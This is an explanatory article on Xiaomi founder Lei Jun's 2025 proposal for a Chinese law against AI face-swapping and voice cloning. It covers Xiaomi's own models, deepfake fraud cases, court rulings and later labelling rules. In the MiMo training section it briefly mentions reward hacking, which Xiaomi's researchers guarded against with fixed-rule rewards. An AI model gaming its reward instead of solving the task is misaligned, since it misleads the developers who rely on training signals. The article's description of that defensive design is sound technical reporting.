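# Lei Jun's proposal for a law on AI face-swapping and voice imitation, and his wider record on AI rules

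## Lei Jun as NPC deputy and head of an AI company

On 4 March 2025 Lei Jun, the founder and chief executive of the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, proposed that China write a dedicated law against the abuse of AI face-swapping and voice imitation. He made the proposal as a deputy to the National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature, five months after videos with clones of his voice spread online.

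Face-swapping means putting a real person's face into a synthetic or altered picture or video. Voice imitation today mostly means voice cloning, in which software uses a recorded sample of a person speaking to generate new speech in that voice. The Chinese catchphrase *AI huanlian nisheng* covers both. Chinese regulators use a wider term, deep synthesis, for any generation or alteration of text, images, audio or video with AI, which includes synthetic newsreaders as well as fake celebrity endorsements.

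### Career and seat in the legislature

Lei was born in Hubei province in 1969 and began a computer science degree at Wuhan University in 1987. In his annual speech of August 2023 (reposted by Ganhuoku, 2023), he recalls earning four years of credits in two, selling an encryption program he had written with a friend, and turning his work on computer viruses into a journal paper. While still a student, he started his first company with three partners, but it ran out of money. He joined the software firm Kingsoft in 1992, became its chief executive in 1998 and left that post in 2007, after the firm listed on the Hong Kong stock market. In April 2010 he founded Xiaomi with several partners. The company became known for smartphones and now also sells wearables, household devices and electric cars. Lei has been an NPC deputy since 2013, first for Guangdong province and since 2018 for Beijing.

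The NPC meets in full once a year, in March, alongside a national advisory body, the CPPCC, and the two meetings are known in China as the Two Sessions. Its Standing Committee passes most laws during the rest of the year. A deputy can take part in a bill (*yi'an*) or file a suggestion (*jianyi*). A bill is a formal legislative motion and needs the backing of a whole delegation or at least 30 deputies, while a single deputy can file a suggestion. The NPC's staff forward suggestions to the ministry, court or other state body responsible for the subject, which by China's law on deputies must answer within three months, or six if the matter is broad or difficult. Officials may adopt the idea, promise to study it or explain why they will do nothing, and no vote follows.

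Lei's proposals are suggestions, so his call for a law on face-swapping started no legislative procedure. A bill would have gone to a committee, but in practice bills often get little further than suggestions. Deputies filed 268 bills at the 2025 session, according to Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, and the NPC referred them to its ten special committees, which consulted the ministries concerned. Regulators agreed "in principle" with a proposed law for the drone economy, then argued that a full statute would be premature. The National Data Administration preferred carrying out existing policy to a proposed data law. Changhao found no meaningful update on the much-discussed general AI law in the committees' year-end reports.

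A suggestion can draw attention, and Lei is better placed than most deputies to attract it. Xiaomi published his 2025 suggestions on its official social media account on the eve of the session, and news sites such as Laoyaoba (2025) carried them in full.

### The large-model strategy of 2023

In the same speech of 14 August 2023, Lei set out Xiaomi's approach to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Xiaomi had formed its first AI team, for computer vision, in 2016 and a dedicated large-model team in April 2023. By August, more than 3,000 people there worked on AI. Lei announced that Xiaomi would focus on lightweight models that run on the user's own device. According to *Xiaomi to Continue its Quest for High-end Products With Big Models* (Zou, 2023), he said this set Xiaomi apart from the internet companies.

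His stated reason was data security. A phone that generates answers on the device does not have to send the user's words to a server. City News Service's report on the speech gave a second reason, which was that a model on the device does not need the expensive computing capacity that online services like ChatGPT rely on. The plan also suited a company that sells phones, since a better on-device model gives customers a reason to upgrade.

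The size of the models makes them hard to run on a phone. The device has to hold a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, in memory while the model runs. At two bytes each, 1.3 billion parameters take up 2.6 gigabytes and 6.4 billion take up almost 13, before any compression. The best-equipped phone Lei presented that evening had 24 gigabytes of memory, and most phones have far less.

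Xiaomi developed models of both sizes. The model Lei showed running on a phone had 1.3 billion parameters (Ma, 2023), and he said it performed as well as a cloud model in some uses. The larger one, MiLM-6B, had 6.4 billion. It scored 60.2 on C-Eval, a Chinese-language test of knowledge and language understanding, which DIGITIMES reported was tenth overall and first among models of its size. Lei also opened trials of a large-model version of Xiao AI, Xiaomi's voice assistant, which then had 110 million monthly users. Xiaomi's November 2023 results listed the first on-device features in its operating system, HyperOS, including image search and a tool that extends a picture beyond its edges.

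### The MiMo models

In April 2025 Xiaomi began releasing a new family of models called MiMo. The first was still small, but Xiaomi now aimed to make a small model reason well rather than fit one into a phone. The technical report *MiMo* (2025) describes how Xiaomi's researchers trained a model of 7 billion parameters from scratch on about 25 trillion tokens, the word fragments that such models process. They raised the share of mathematics and code to roughly 70% in the second of three training stages, and in the third they added worked answers generated by other reasoning models.

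Then came reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The researchers collected 130,000 problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a program can check. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and each answer *i* receives a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*. Its advantage, which decides how far training reinforces or discourages it, is

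*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose two of eight answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. This often happens with hard programming tasks, because the usual rule rewards only code that passes every test. Xiaomi's researchers therefore gave partial credit. They sorted each task's tests by difficulty and rewarded the model for the levels it passed, an idea they took from the scoring of the International Olympiad in Informatics. They used fixed rules for all rewards to prevent reward hacking, in which a model collects points without solving the problem.

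The finished model did well on the kinds of problems it had been trained to solve. It scored 55.4 on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, against 50.7 for OpenAI's o1-mini, and 57.8 against 53.8 on a set of programming problems. It was well behind o1-mini on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (58.6 against 80.3), and on a test of following instructions (61.0 against 84.8). o1-mini came out in 2024, and both models are long out of date.

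MiMo became a commercial service in 2026. That spring, Xiaomi opened a public beta of the MiMo-V2.5 series. The series included V2.5-Pro, Xiaomi's most powerful model up to then, for software engineering and other long tasks. Xiaomi has since added the newer V2.6-Pro and V2.6-Flash to its subscription plan. Subscribers use these models over the internet, so their data is sent to a server. Lei's 2023 argument for keeping AI on the phone does not apply to this part of the business.

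Xiaomi's research and development budget has grown too. In August 2023 Lei promised more than 100 billion yuan over five years. By March 2026 the company had announced 200 billion yuan for the next five, according to San Yan Technology's *Lei Jun submitted five proposals at the Two Sessions* (2026). That money also has to pay for chips, operating systems and robots, so it is only an upper limit on what Xiaomi will spend on AI.

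### Speech models that can copy a voice

Xiaomi's own models can clone voices. One of them, MiMo-Audio, can also continue a recording in the same voice, a skill its makers had not trained it for. *MiMo-Audio* (2025) describes a tokenizer, a component that cuts sound into 25 slices a second and turns each slice into eight code numbers. Many earlier systems kept mainly the content of speech, but Xiaomi's researchers wanted a code detailed enough to rebuild the original sound, so it also carries the speaker's timbre. A language model then learned to predict the next stretch of sound from what came before, using more than 100 million hours of audio from sources such as podcasts, audiobooks, news broadcasts and interviews.

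To test whether the model could change one voice into another, the researchers gave it 16 pairs of clips. In each pair, speakers A and B said the same thing. The researchers then gave the model a new sentence from A to repeat in B's voice. It could hardly do this early in training, but after about 0.7 trillion tokens its scores on this task, speech translation and spoken general knowledge all rose steeply. The need for matched pairs is a weak safeguard, since an impersonator could produce them by reading aloud 16 sentences that the victim has already said in public.

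The report ends with a list of the model's limitations, including trouble with background music, breaks in timbre during dialogue and mispronounced formulas. The list does not mention consent or misuse. Yet the researchers put the model's files online for download, and once someone runs the model on their own machine, Xiaomi has little means of checking whose voice goes into it.

A later commercial product, Xiaomi's mimo-v2.5-tts-voiceclone, does not need the pairs. It needs a single reference recording, which can be as short as a few seconds, and no further training. In the release note, Xiaomi says the model keeps a speaker's breath, rhythm and habitual pauses, and suggests using it to replicate a podcaster, a voice actor, a brand's spokesperson or oneself. The user types the text and can also direct the performance, for instance by asking for a sharp or gloating tone. In its developer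 guide, *Speech Synthesis (MiMo-V2.5-TTS Series)*, Xiaomi offers to "replicate any voice from audio samples", and the sample can be an mp3 file. The three speech models in the series reached Xiaomi's web studio on 24 April 2026, and on 11 May Xiaomi added a button to export the audio they generate (Xiaomi, 2026). Developers could use the models free for a limited time.

Xiaomi titled the release note "Your Voice, Under Your Control", but does not mention in it that the owner of a voice should agree to the copying, or warn about fraud or impersonation. Rules on consent and misuse may be in the terms of use, where companies often put them, and the service may screen uploads without advertising it. Cloning with permission also has many ordinary uses, such as dubbing and audiobooks, and Lei's complaint in 2025 was about abuse of the technology. The omission is still awkward, because Lei had named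 easily obtained source material and a low technical threshold among the reasons why face-swapping and voice imitation are hard to police, and 13 months later his company lowered that threshold with a tool that can copy a voice from a few seconds of sound.

### Suggestions on education, devices and robots

Lei's other AI suggestions are mostly about growth. In March 2024 he filed four, none of them on face-swapping, according to Yicai's summary. He argued that many industries lacked people with basic AI skills and that top specialists were scarce. He therefore proposed that schools teach AI from the compulsory years (grades 1 to 9), that universities open more AI degrees, and that the state support large technology firms and educational institutions in training people for applied work. Xiaomi would benefit as an employer, as would every other technology company. In a separate suggestion on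 manufacturing, which was closer to a request for industrial support, Lei asked for factories to adopt large language models faster and for the state to back leading enterprises that take on major projects in the field.

In 2025, Lei submitted a suggestion on AI devices, meaning phones, cars, wearables, home appliances and robots with AI built in. He complained that manufacturers did not agree on what counts as an AI device or how to grade its abilities. He wrote that China should have a first version of a standards system by 2027 and the world's leading one by 2030. He also wanted two or three internationally leading operating system platforms by 2030, so that AI agents on a device could work smoothly with other companies' apps. According to the text in Laoyaoba, he asked for consumer subsidies for AI devices, special research funds, and a place for leading device makers in major state projects.

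Xiaomi sells nearly everything on that list and has its own operating system. Common standards would help buyers compare products and could also benefit smaller manufacturers. But the subsidies would lower the price of Xiaomi's own goods at public expense, and Lei's phrase "leading device makers" plainly fits the company he founded.

In 2026 Lei turned to humanoid robots, which he called "apprentices" that had yet to become regular workers. By 2027, he wanted robots in particular industrial settings to average more than 10,000 hours between failures and succeed at each task more than 99% of the time. Gasgoo's *2026 Two Sessions* (2026) equates the first target to about 500 days of work at 20 hours a day. Even at 99%, a robot that performs one task a minute would fail about five times in an eight-hour shift, and somebody would have to deal with each failure.

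To get there, Lei suggested that factories open more workstations to robots and, according to Gasgoo, that the government help with subsidies and policy incentives. Xiaomi has a direct interest in this as well. On the day he announced the suggestion, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that Xiaomi's humanoid robots had already begun trials, and the company had put a four-legged robot on sale in 2023. But Lei also asked for rules that would bind both Xiaomi and its competitors. San Yan Technology lists a unique identification code for every humanoid robot, safety standards, and stronger protection of data and privacy where robots work.

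The dangers Lei discusses in these texts are closely tied to the products. His 2023 speech addressed the security of users' data, and his face-swapping suggestion addressed fraud, damaged reputations and the misuse of people's faces and voices. In that speech and his five suggestions of 2025, he does not discuss the larger risks that many AI researchers debate, such as systems that escape human control or help someone build a weapon. The closest he comes is asking for a consensus on AI ethics and for some ethics in primary and secondary school AI textbooks.

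## The cloned-voice videos of 2024 and the proposal of March 2025

### The fake Lei Jun

In October 2024, around China's National Day holiday, users of Chinese short-video platforms posted large numbers of clips in which a copy of Lei's voice ranted about traffic jams, video games and *tiaoxiu*, the practice of making people work on weekends in exchange for longer public holidays. Some clips contained swearing. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *你的声音被谁“偷”走了* (2025), an investigation into who "stole" people's voices, that the clips at one point reached the trending list. Xinhua refers only to a well-known entrepreneur, but Zhao and Xu (2025), in *Oversight of AI-generated content urged amid misuse*, name Lei and describe similar rants.

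Lei responded in a video. He said that the affair troubled him and made him uncomfortable, and that he hoped everyone would stop "playing" with it. *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (Cao, 2025) gives his next words in English as "I don't think using AI in this way is a good thing."

Neither Xinhua nor Zhao and Xu name the software used to make the clips, but similar products needed very little recorded speech. Reporters from the newspaper 21st Century Business Herald tested one that charged 198 yuan (about $27) for a custom voice. Its "instant" cloning needed a sample of five to eight seconds, and its more accurate "professional" version needed between one minute and an hour. Anyone could get that much of Lei's speech from one of his product launches.

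### Cloned celebrities in the news

The subject returned to the news in February 2025, three weeks before the legislature met. Xinhua's reporters found dozens of voice-synthesis apps in an app store, the most popular with more than ten million downloads. Customer service at one of them said that a member who paid 198 yuan could say "12345" to the camera a few times, and the app would generate videos of that person talking about anything. The reporters tried it with celebrities' voices. The results were almost indistinguishable from the originals, and the app did not ask for proof that the celebrity had agreed.

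A few days later the state broadcaster CCTV reported that online shops would make a fake celebrity recording to order for a few dozen yuan. Its report, reproduced in the OECD's *Celebrities Targeted by Deepfake Fraud* (2025), suggests that making a convincing fake took some skill. The simple face-swapping apps CCTV tried had fixed scenes and produced unconvincing results. Free open-source programs made better fakes, but an expert called them "semi-professional" because users had to adjust many settings. Livestreamers were teaching people how to use the programs.

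Much of what the reporters found was worse than the jokes about Lei. Sellers had used the face and voice of Zhang Wenhong, a Shanghai doctor who became famous during the pandemic, to advertise protein bars. Many older viewers believed the advertisement and placed orders, according to Shine's *Whose voice is it anyway?* (2025). Zhang complained to the platforms repeatedly, but there were multiple accounts, which kept changing. In another case, a caller imitating an old man's grandson got 20,000 yuan by saying he had hit someone and would go to prison unless he paid compensation. Xinhua put the losses in some similar frauds at more than a million yuan.

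News coverage often groups Lei's case with these frauds. Sixth Tone's *Two Sessions*, for example, describes him as a target of scams. But the clips described by Xinhua and by Zhao and Xu were mockery, and Chinese law treats a rude joke differently from a false claim or a fake advertisement.

Mockery can be unlawful even if the maker earns nothing from it. China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, dropped an older requirement that the unauthorised use of someone's likeness be for profit. Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025) describes a case in which a man called Sun used AI to turn the profile photo of an acquaintance, Cheng, into a cartoon figure in revealing clothes and posted it in a photography chat group. Sun had to apologise publicly and pay for Cheng's mental distress, because other members could recognise Cheng and the picture had led to demeaning talk. The sexual content makes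 this a much easier case than one about a cloned voice complaining about traffic.

A false statement of fact does a different kind of damage, because people may act on it. Pang Donglai, a supermarket company, complained that accounts had cloned the voice of its founder, Yu Donglai, and added misleading text that confused the public. The Civil Code protects the reputation of companies as well as people, so if someone uses an executive's cloned voice to say falsely that his company's cars are unsafe, both he and the company can have a claim.

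Buyers are also victims of fake advertising. In a case before the Beijing Internet Court, a bookshop's promoter had posted a video that combined lecture footage of Li, a well-known speaker on parenting, with an AI copy of Li's voice. Viewers could easily think Li endorsed the books. The court held the shop jointly liable with the promoter because the shop profited from the video and should have checked for permission. If someone lies to obtain money, the police can also treat it as criminal fraud.

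### What Lei asked for

Lei's suggestion on face-swapping and voice imitation was the last of the five he published on 4 March 2025. "I am one of the primary victims myself," he said in an interview that day, quoted in TMTPost's *Xiaomi CEO Calls for Legislation to Tackle AI Face-Swapping and Voice-Cloning Issues* (2025). The suggestion does not mention his own case. In the full text in Laoyaoba, Lei first notes how popular the technology has become in film, advertising and social media. He then calls its abuse a *zhongzaiqu*, literally the area hit hardest by a disaster, and lists violations of likeness and personal information, fraud, and large-scale damage to reputations that is hard to repair.

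Lei gives three reasons why the abuse is difficult to control: the source material is easy to get, the tools require little skill, and offenders and their methods are well hidden. The February reports support all three, with some reservation about how little skill a convincing face requires. Zhang's trouble with ever-changing accounts is the clearest example of how well offenders hide.

Lei's first request was for a single-issue law (*danxingfa*), a statute on one problem instead of on AI in general. He argued that the existing rules on face-swapping and voice imitation were scattered, too general and too low in the legal hierarchy, and that the authorities' responsibilities overlapped or were unclear. He said a new law should set firm limits on the use of the technology, improve the rules of evidence and increase the criminal penalties for offences committed with AI. He also wanted it to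 sort uses into categories and grades, so that the rules fit the risk.

In China, a rule's legal rank limits what it can do. On their own authority, a ministry's rules can create only warnings, public criticism and modest fines. The national legislature can set much heavier penalties, create crimes and decide who has to prove what in court. A narrow statute might also be easier to pass than a general AI law, since legislators would not have to settle every other dispute about AI. Lei's wording was cautious, however. Under a heading about speeding up legislation, he asked the state to "explore" introducing such a law, and he offered no draft articles.

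He did not say where the red lines should run either. The proposal has no rule on what counts as consent, whether public figures must tolerate more than private people, or how to treat imitation that nobody could mistake for the original. In his request on evidence, he did not specify whether victims should get help proving that a recording is synthetic or identifying the person behind an account, which call for different rules. He also asked for heavier punishment, but China's Criminal Law already allows life imprisonment for the largest frauds, and longer sentences would do little about callers whom the police cannot find.

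Lei's second request covered the whole chain that a fake passes through, from software providers and content makers to online platforms and the users who share clips. He also included financial firms and telecom operators, which makes sense for fraud, where the victim receives a call and then transfers money. Lei wanted all of them to help prevent abuse, block it while it is happening and punish it afterwards, with authorities in different regions and departments working together.

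The specific measures are narrower than this list suggests. Lei asked the state to "support" platform companies in developing technology to detect deep synthesis accurately. He wanted messaging apps and content platforms to put more staff and money into patrols, complaint channels and emergency procedures to block harmful content in time. He also wanted to "encourage" industry pledges, awards for well-run platforms and cooperation across borders. The heading mentions enforcing responsibilities and duties, but the text sets no deadline for removing a clip and no penalty for a platform that leaves it up, and it gives banks and telecom operators no tasks.

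The proposal is equally lenient toward the makers of cloning software, although cloned-voice videos start with their tools. Lei could have asked them to verify a speaker's consent before copying a voice, for example by having the speaker read out a random sentence. An old recording of a celebrity would fail this test. Such a requirement would also have applied to Xiaomi, which began offering voice cloning the following year.

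A summary in the official Science and Technology Daily (2025) included the proposed law and the support for platforms' detection tools but omitted the other platform measures. In a 4 March commentary listed in the OECD's *Lei Jun Urges Strict Regulations on AI Face-Swapping and Voice Synthesis* (2025), 21st Century Business Herald argued that regulators should focus on the spread of fakes. That priority is sensible because much of the software is free to download, and regulators can inspect a few large platforms more easily than millions of private computers. However, it does not help with fraudulent phone calls, which never appear on a platform.

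Lei's third request was for public education. He considered teenagers vulnerable because they are curious about new technology, and old people because many lack digital skills. He proposed campaigns for the elderly, advice on protecting one's face, voice and fingerprints, and lessons in "spotting the flaws" on the social media and video platforms where fakes circulate. He also wanted people to know how to report fakes.

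The lessons in spotting flaws will probably become less useful over time. Niu Shaodong, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Xinhua that AI speech had gone in two years from obviously fake to hard to distinguish from real speech. A student Xinhua interviewed had often listened to a famous singer's cover songs without suspecting that AI had made them. Checking who is calling is safer than listening for flaws in the voice. In the February coverage, the cybersecurity executive Zhang Bo advised people to confirm a request for money through another channel, such as by phoning the person, which works however good the clone is.

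### The law that victims already had

Lei argued that China needed a new statute because victims could rely only on scattered provisions about privacy, likeness and reputation in the country's basic laws. The provisions were scattered in March 2025, but they gave victims more protection than his wording suggests.

Under Article 1019 of the Civil Code, nobody may make, use or publish another person's likeness without consent unless the law provides otherwise. The article also forbids infringing a likeness by forging it with information technology, which closely fits face-swapping. Article 1023 extends the protection of likeness to a person's voice, with any necessary adjustments. The code also lets a victim demand that a platform take down unlawful content, and a platform that fails to act becomes liable for the further harm. In urgent cases, the victim can ask a court to order the offender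 to stop before the trial ends.

The Beijing Internet Court had applied the voice provision to AI about ten months before Lei's proposal. Yin, a professional voice actress, discovered that people were using her voice in videos and audiobooks she had never recorded. She traced the voice to a text-to-speech product in a dubbing app. The product was based only on a single recording she had made for a media company. That company owned the copyright in the recording and had passed the audio to a software developer, which used it to train the product and sold the product through a cloud platform. The app's operator had bought access through a reseller.

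The main legal question was whether a synthetic voice could still be hers. The judges reasoned that a voice is distinctive and stable enough to identify a person. They held that an AI version has the same protection if the general public, or people in the relevant field, can link it to that person by its timbre, intonation and style of pronunciation. They compared the two voices in court and found them highly consistent. The reference to a relevant field helped Yin, since a voice actress may be unknown to most people but familiar to those who follow dubbing. It would make little difference to Lei, because millions of people know his voice.

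The media company argued that it had the rights to the recording. The judges answered that copyright in a recording does not include the right to let others turn the speaker's voice into an AI product. The law firm Marks & Clerk concludes that commercial users need specific, explicit permission for this and that an ordinary copyright licence is not enough.

Yin had asked for 600,000 yuan. On 23 April 2024, the court ordered the media company and the developer to pay her 250,000 yuan (about $35,000), according to a summary by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The developer and the app's operator also had to apologise. The operator owed no damages, because it had paid a reasonable price and had reason to believe the product was properly licensed. The cloud platform and the reseller were not at fault either. Nobody appealed.

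The ruling shows that a victim could win without a new statute, at least against companies that had signed contracts and kept records. Lei's text does not mention the ruling or list the right to one's voice among the provisions that victims could use. Still, the ruling offers only weak support to someone in Zhang's position. Chinese courts do not have to follow an earlier judgment of this kind, and a lawsuit is slow compared with how long a video circulates. The anonymous owner of a throwaway account also has no contracts to examine and may have no money to pay.

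Lei is also right that the law could divide one grievance among several rights. The Beijing Internet Court heard a case about Liao, who made popular videos in historical dress. A company had turned the videos into templates that let paying users replace Liao's face with another. The judges found no violation of Liao's likeness rights, because the company had removed the face and viewers would not identify Liao by the remaining make-up, clothes and lighting. But they found that the company had infringed Liao's rights in personal information by processing Liao's facial data without consent to remove the face. Liao won an apology and compensation.

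Experts interviewed by Xinhua argued that a voiceprint is biometric data and therefore sensitive personal information, which has stricter protection under the Personal Information Protection Law than other personal information.

The rules that dealt most directly with face-swapping and voice imitation were the deep synthesis provisions, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, and two ministries. The CAC published a draft in January 2022, available in English as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), and the final version took effect on 10 January 2023. Both versions required services that edit faces or voices to label swapped faces and imitated voices conspicuously, and to prompt users to inform the person concerned and get that person's separate consent. The draft also required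 services to check users' real identities, keep logs and make synthetic content traceable.

On paper, the rules already dealt with consent, labels and hidden offenders two years before Lei's proposal. But the consent rule only requires the service to remind the user to ask for permission, and a user who intends to deceive someone will ignore the reminder. Xinhua's reporters could enter celebrities' voices without showing any authorisation. Where no higher law set a penalty, the draft capped fines at 100,000 yuan, a trivial sum for a large technology company. The logging rules do not cover someone who runs an open-source program at home.

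The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, added fairly little. They prohibit services offered to the public from violating people's likeness, reputation or privacy, and they refer back to the deep synthesis provisions for labelling. The CAC issued them with six other bodies, which illustrates Lei's complaint about overlapping authorities. His criticism of the law is therefore strongest on enforcement. People already had a basic right to object to a copied voice, but China lacked both a quick way to find anonymous offenders and penalties large enough to matter to platforms and software makers.

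### The missing rule on parody

A law banning all unauthorised copies of a voice would have covered every clip of the fake Lei, including the harmless ones. Lei does not say whether he wanted such a ban. The Civil Code allows some uses of a likeness without consent, including news reporting, teaching and other acts in the public interest, but it has no explicit exception for parody or satire. Someone who imitates a famous executive to criticise his company would have to argue that the imitation served the public interest.

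A law could reasonably be stricter with AI than with a human impressionist, because a clone can sound exactly like its target and viewers of a reposted clip may not know that it began as a joke. A clear label would remove much of that danger without spoiling the joke. But it would not satisfy someone who objects to being made to say vulgar things at all, which seems to have been part of Lei's discomfort in October. Legislators would have to decide whether a label is enough. Their decision would also affect who can make fun of the rich and powerful, since famous businesspeople are among the most likely to sue.

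Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, told CCTV that existing law does not prohibit synthesis itself but does prohibit illegal and unreasonable uses, especially releasing synthetic material without a label.

### Similar proposals at the 2025 session

Other delegates at the Two Sessions shared Lei's concern. On 4 March, Fu counted nearly ten in the Finance Associated Press who had made suggestions about AI fakes, fraud and related abuses. Li Dongsheng, the chairman of the electronics maker TCL and an NPC deputy, wanted labelling rules quickly, clear penalties for AI providers that ignored them, and defined responsibilities for platforms and users. Zhong Zheng, the chief financial officer of the appliance maker Midea and also a deputy, asked for stricter checks on AI videos and compulsory warning labels. Both plans, as summarised in Wang's *TCL, Midea Executives Propose Stricter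 AI Rules to Combat Deepfakes* (2025), were less ambitious than a new statute but easier to carry out. Lei mentioned the draft labelling rules only as part of the existing framework, and regulators issued the final version later that month. Global Times' *NPC deputies, CPPCC members call for stronger governance on AI deepfakes* (2025) adds that Li also wanted new laws. The actor Jin Dong, a member of the advisory CPPCC, called for stricter regulation because swindlers had used fake videos of him to cheat fans of his television dramas.

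## What regulators, courts and police have done since the proposal

In early December 2026, 21 months after Lei's proposal, China still had no dedicated law on face-swapping and voice imitation. Regulators had put labelling rules into force and published two relevant drafts, and the country's highest court had told judges how to apply existing law to cloned faces and voices.

| Lei's request in March 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
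|---|---|
| A single-issue law | None; a draft law on online violence covers some deepfakes |
| Firm limits on use | A court opinion treats recognisable copies made without consent as infringements |
| Better rules of evidence | Hidden labels can help trace a file; the draft law would bring in the police to help some victims collect evidence |
| Heavier criminal penalties | The top court promises severe punishment, but under existing criminal law |
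| Categories and grades of use | Separate rules for separate products, with no common scale of risk |
| Duties for software makers, platforms and users | Labelling duties in force since September 2025; a draft on virtual humans would add more |
| Public education | The draft law would put online violence on the school curriculum |

### Labels on AI-generated content

The CAC and three other agencies published their measures for labelling AI-generated content on 14 March 2025, ten days after Lei's proposal. The measures did not originate with his proposal, as the CAC had released a draft in September 2024, before the cloned-voice videos spread. They took effect on 1 September 2025.

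Biometric Update's *China’s draft rules on AI ‘virtual humans’ target biometric deepfakes* summarises the requirement as visible and technical labels on text, images, audio and video. People can see or hear a visible label. For a cloned voice it can be a spoken notice or a rhythmic signal, and for a video it is a notice on the opening frame and near the player. The technical label is in the file's metadata, which players do not normally display. It identifies the content as synthetic and gives the service that produced it and a reference number.

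The AI service adds the labels, and the platform checks for them when someone uploads the file. If the platform finds a hidden label, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no hidden label but the uploader declares the use of AI, it marks the content as possibly AI-generated. If it detects only traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected of being AI-generated. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI, and check their labelling.

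The labelling measures give platforms firmer duties than Lei had asked for, but a determined user can get around them. A service may supply a file without a visible label if the user requests one and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. The hidden label is also easily lost, because filming a screen with a second phone creates a new file without the original metadata. The measures forbid people to remove labels maliciously, but this will not deter a swindler, and someone who runs open-source software at home may never add a label. In such cases the platform has to rely on the detection technology that Lei wanted the state to support.

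Labelling a clip also does not remove the need for consent. A labelled clip of an AI imitation of Lei swearing could comply with the labelling measures and still violate his right to his voice.

### The draft rules on virtual humans

The CAC dealt with consent more directly on 3 April 2026, when it published draft measures on "digital virtual humans". These are computer-generated figures that look like people and can speak, act or interact, such as livestream hosts and customer service agents. The draft would ban building one from a real person's face or voice without that person's consent. It would also ban using virtual humans to get past face or voice recognition, which banks can use to check identity, according to Biometric Update.

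The draft also requires a prominent label. Mondaq (2026), writing for advertisers, expects this to mean a label throughout the video instead of small print at the start. The draft prohibits false promotion, requires platforms to set up complaint channels and allows fines of up to 200,000 yuan, twice the cap in the 2022 draft on deep synthesis.

Of all the measures since 2025, this draft comes closest to Lei's idea of regulating the whole chain. Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, wrote in an August 2026 commentary for Yicai that the draft divides responsibility among technology suppliers, service providers, users and the platforms that spread the content. According to Chen, the person who actually controls a virtual human bears final responsibility for it. That should make it harder for a seller to blame the software for a fake endorsement.

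As Chen describes the definition, however, a virtual human has to simulate a person's appearance. A cloned voice in a fraudulent phone call or over ordinary footage does not, so the draft's consent rule might not cover it, although the Civil Code would.

The CAC closed its consultation on 6 May 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) then listed the draft as "processing consultation". In August, Chen was still urging the authorities to put the measures into effect soon. No final version appears to have followed. Chen also recommended sorting virtual humans by risk, requiring licences for uses such as medical diagnosis and supervising entertainment uses more lightly. Lei had asked for similar grading 17 months earlier.

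### The Supreme People's Court's opinion

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued a 24-article opinion on disputes involving AI. Besides deepfakes, it covers subjects including price discrimination by algorithms, copyright and accidents involving automated cars. According to Global Times' *China's top court sets rules for AI face-swapping and voice cloning cases* (2026), which cites People's Daily, the court issued the opinion because new legal problems had arisen while China had no dedicated AI law.

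CCTV News's *最高法发文明确“AI换脸拟声”等案件裁判规则* (2026) reports the Supreme People's Court's rules for cases involving AI face-swapping and voice imitation. Anyone who uses AI to turn another person's name or likeness into a recognisable digital figure, and uses or publishes it without consent, infringes that person's rights. So does anyone who trains AI on a person's voice without consent and generates a recognisable imitation of its timbre, intonation and pronunciation style. Whoever controls the clone also violates the person's right to reputation if its false statements or improper behaviour lower that person's standing. Close relatives can sue over digital copies of the dead.

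The voice rule closely follows the Beijing Internet Court's reasoning in the case of the voice actress Yin. In September 2025, that court published eight "typical cases" on AI, which *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing* (National Law Review, 2025) describes as guidance only. The opinion gives judges throughout China the same starting point.

Developers of older cloning systems trained a model on many recordings of one speaker. Newer products, including Xiaomi's own, copy a voice from a short reference clip with no further training, so a defendant might argue that the rule's words "training material" do not cover this method. The argument would probably fail, because the Civil Code protects the voice itself regardless of how someone copies it, and Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) describes the rule as applying to recognisable cloned faces and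 voices in general.

The opinion also confirms that deepfake victims can seek an injunction (a court order to stop) under the Civil Code when waiting would cause serious harm that is difficult to repair. Xinhua gives the example of a person whose altered face appears in false sexual claims.

The opinion supports consumers who seek punitive damages over fake celebrity advertising, provided that the conduct amounts to fraud. China's consumer protection law sets these damages at three times the purchase price, with a minimum of 500 yuan. A person who paid 100 yuan for protein bars because a fake Zhang Wenhong advertised them could claim 500 yuan in addition to a refund. The money goes to the buyer, and the celebrity has to bring a separate claim. The rule could deter an established shop, since a few thousand buyers could together claim millions, but an anonymous seller who has closed the account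 is as hard to sue as before.

The court was more cautious about holding the companies that make AI liable. The lawyer Sarah Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that fault liability is now the general rule, which means a victim normally has to prove that the defendant did something wrong. The judges chose this rule because they feared that stricter liability would discourage innovation while the industry was young. Courts deciding whether a company was at fault are to consider the risks of its system, how well it could foresee and control them, and what it did to prevent harm. A provider can also be liable if it receives proper notice of infringing content and does not act promptly, and so can users who deliberately prompt a system to produce such content.

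This gives makers of voice-cloning software a reason to check consent, even though the opinion doesn't require any particular check. A company that asks speakers to read out a random sentence has better evidence to show a judge that it tried to prevent abuse than one that accepts any uploaded recording. But the victim still has to argue the point in court, whereas a statute could have required the check.

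According to Zhao, the document is a policy document that guides courts in applying existing law. It carries considerable practical weight, but it is not a statute or one of the court's formal judicial interpretations, which judges may cite as a legal basis for their decisions. Unlike a statute, it cannot authorise the CAC to fine a platform or the courts to impose a longer prison sentence. Global Times reports that the court promised severe punishment for deliberate crimes committed with AI, but the Criminal Law still determines what counts as an offence and what sentence judges can impose.

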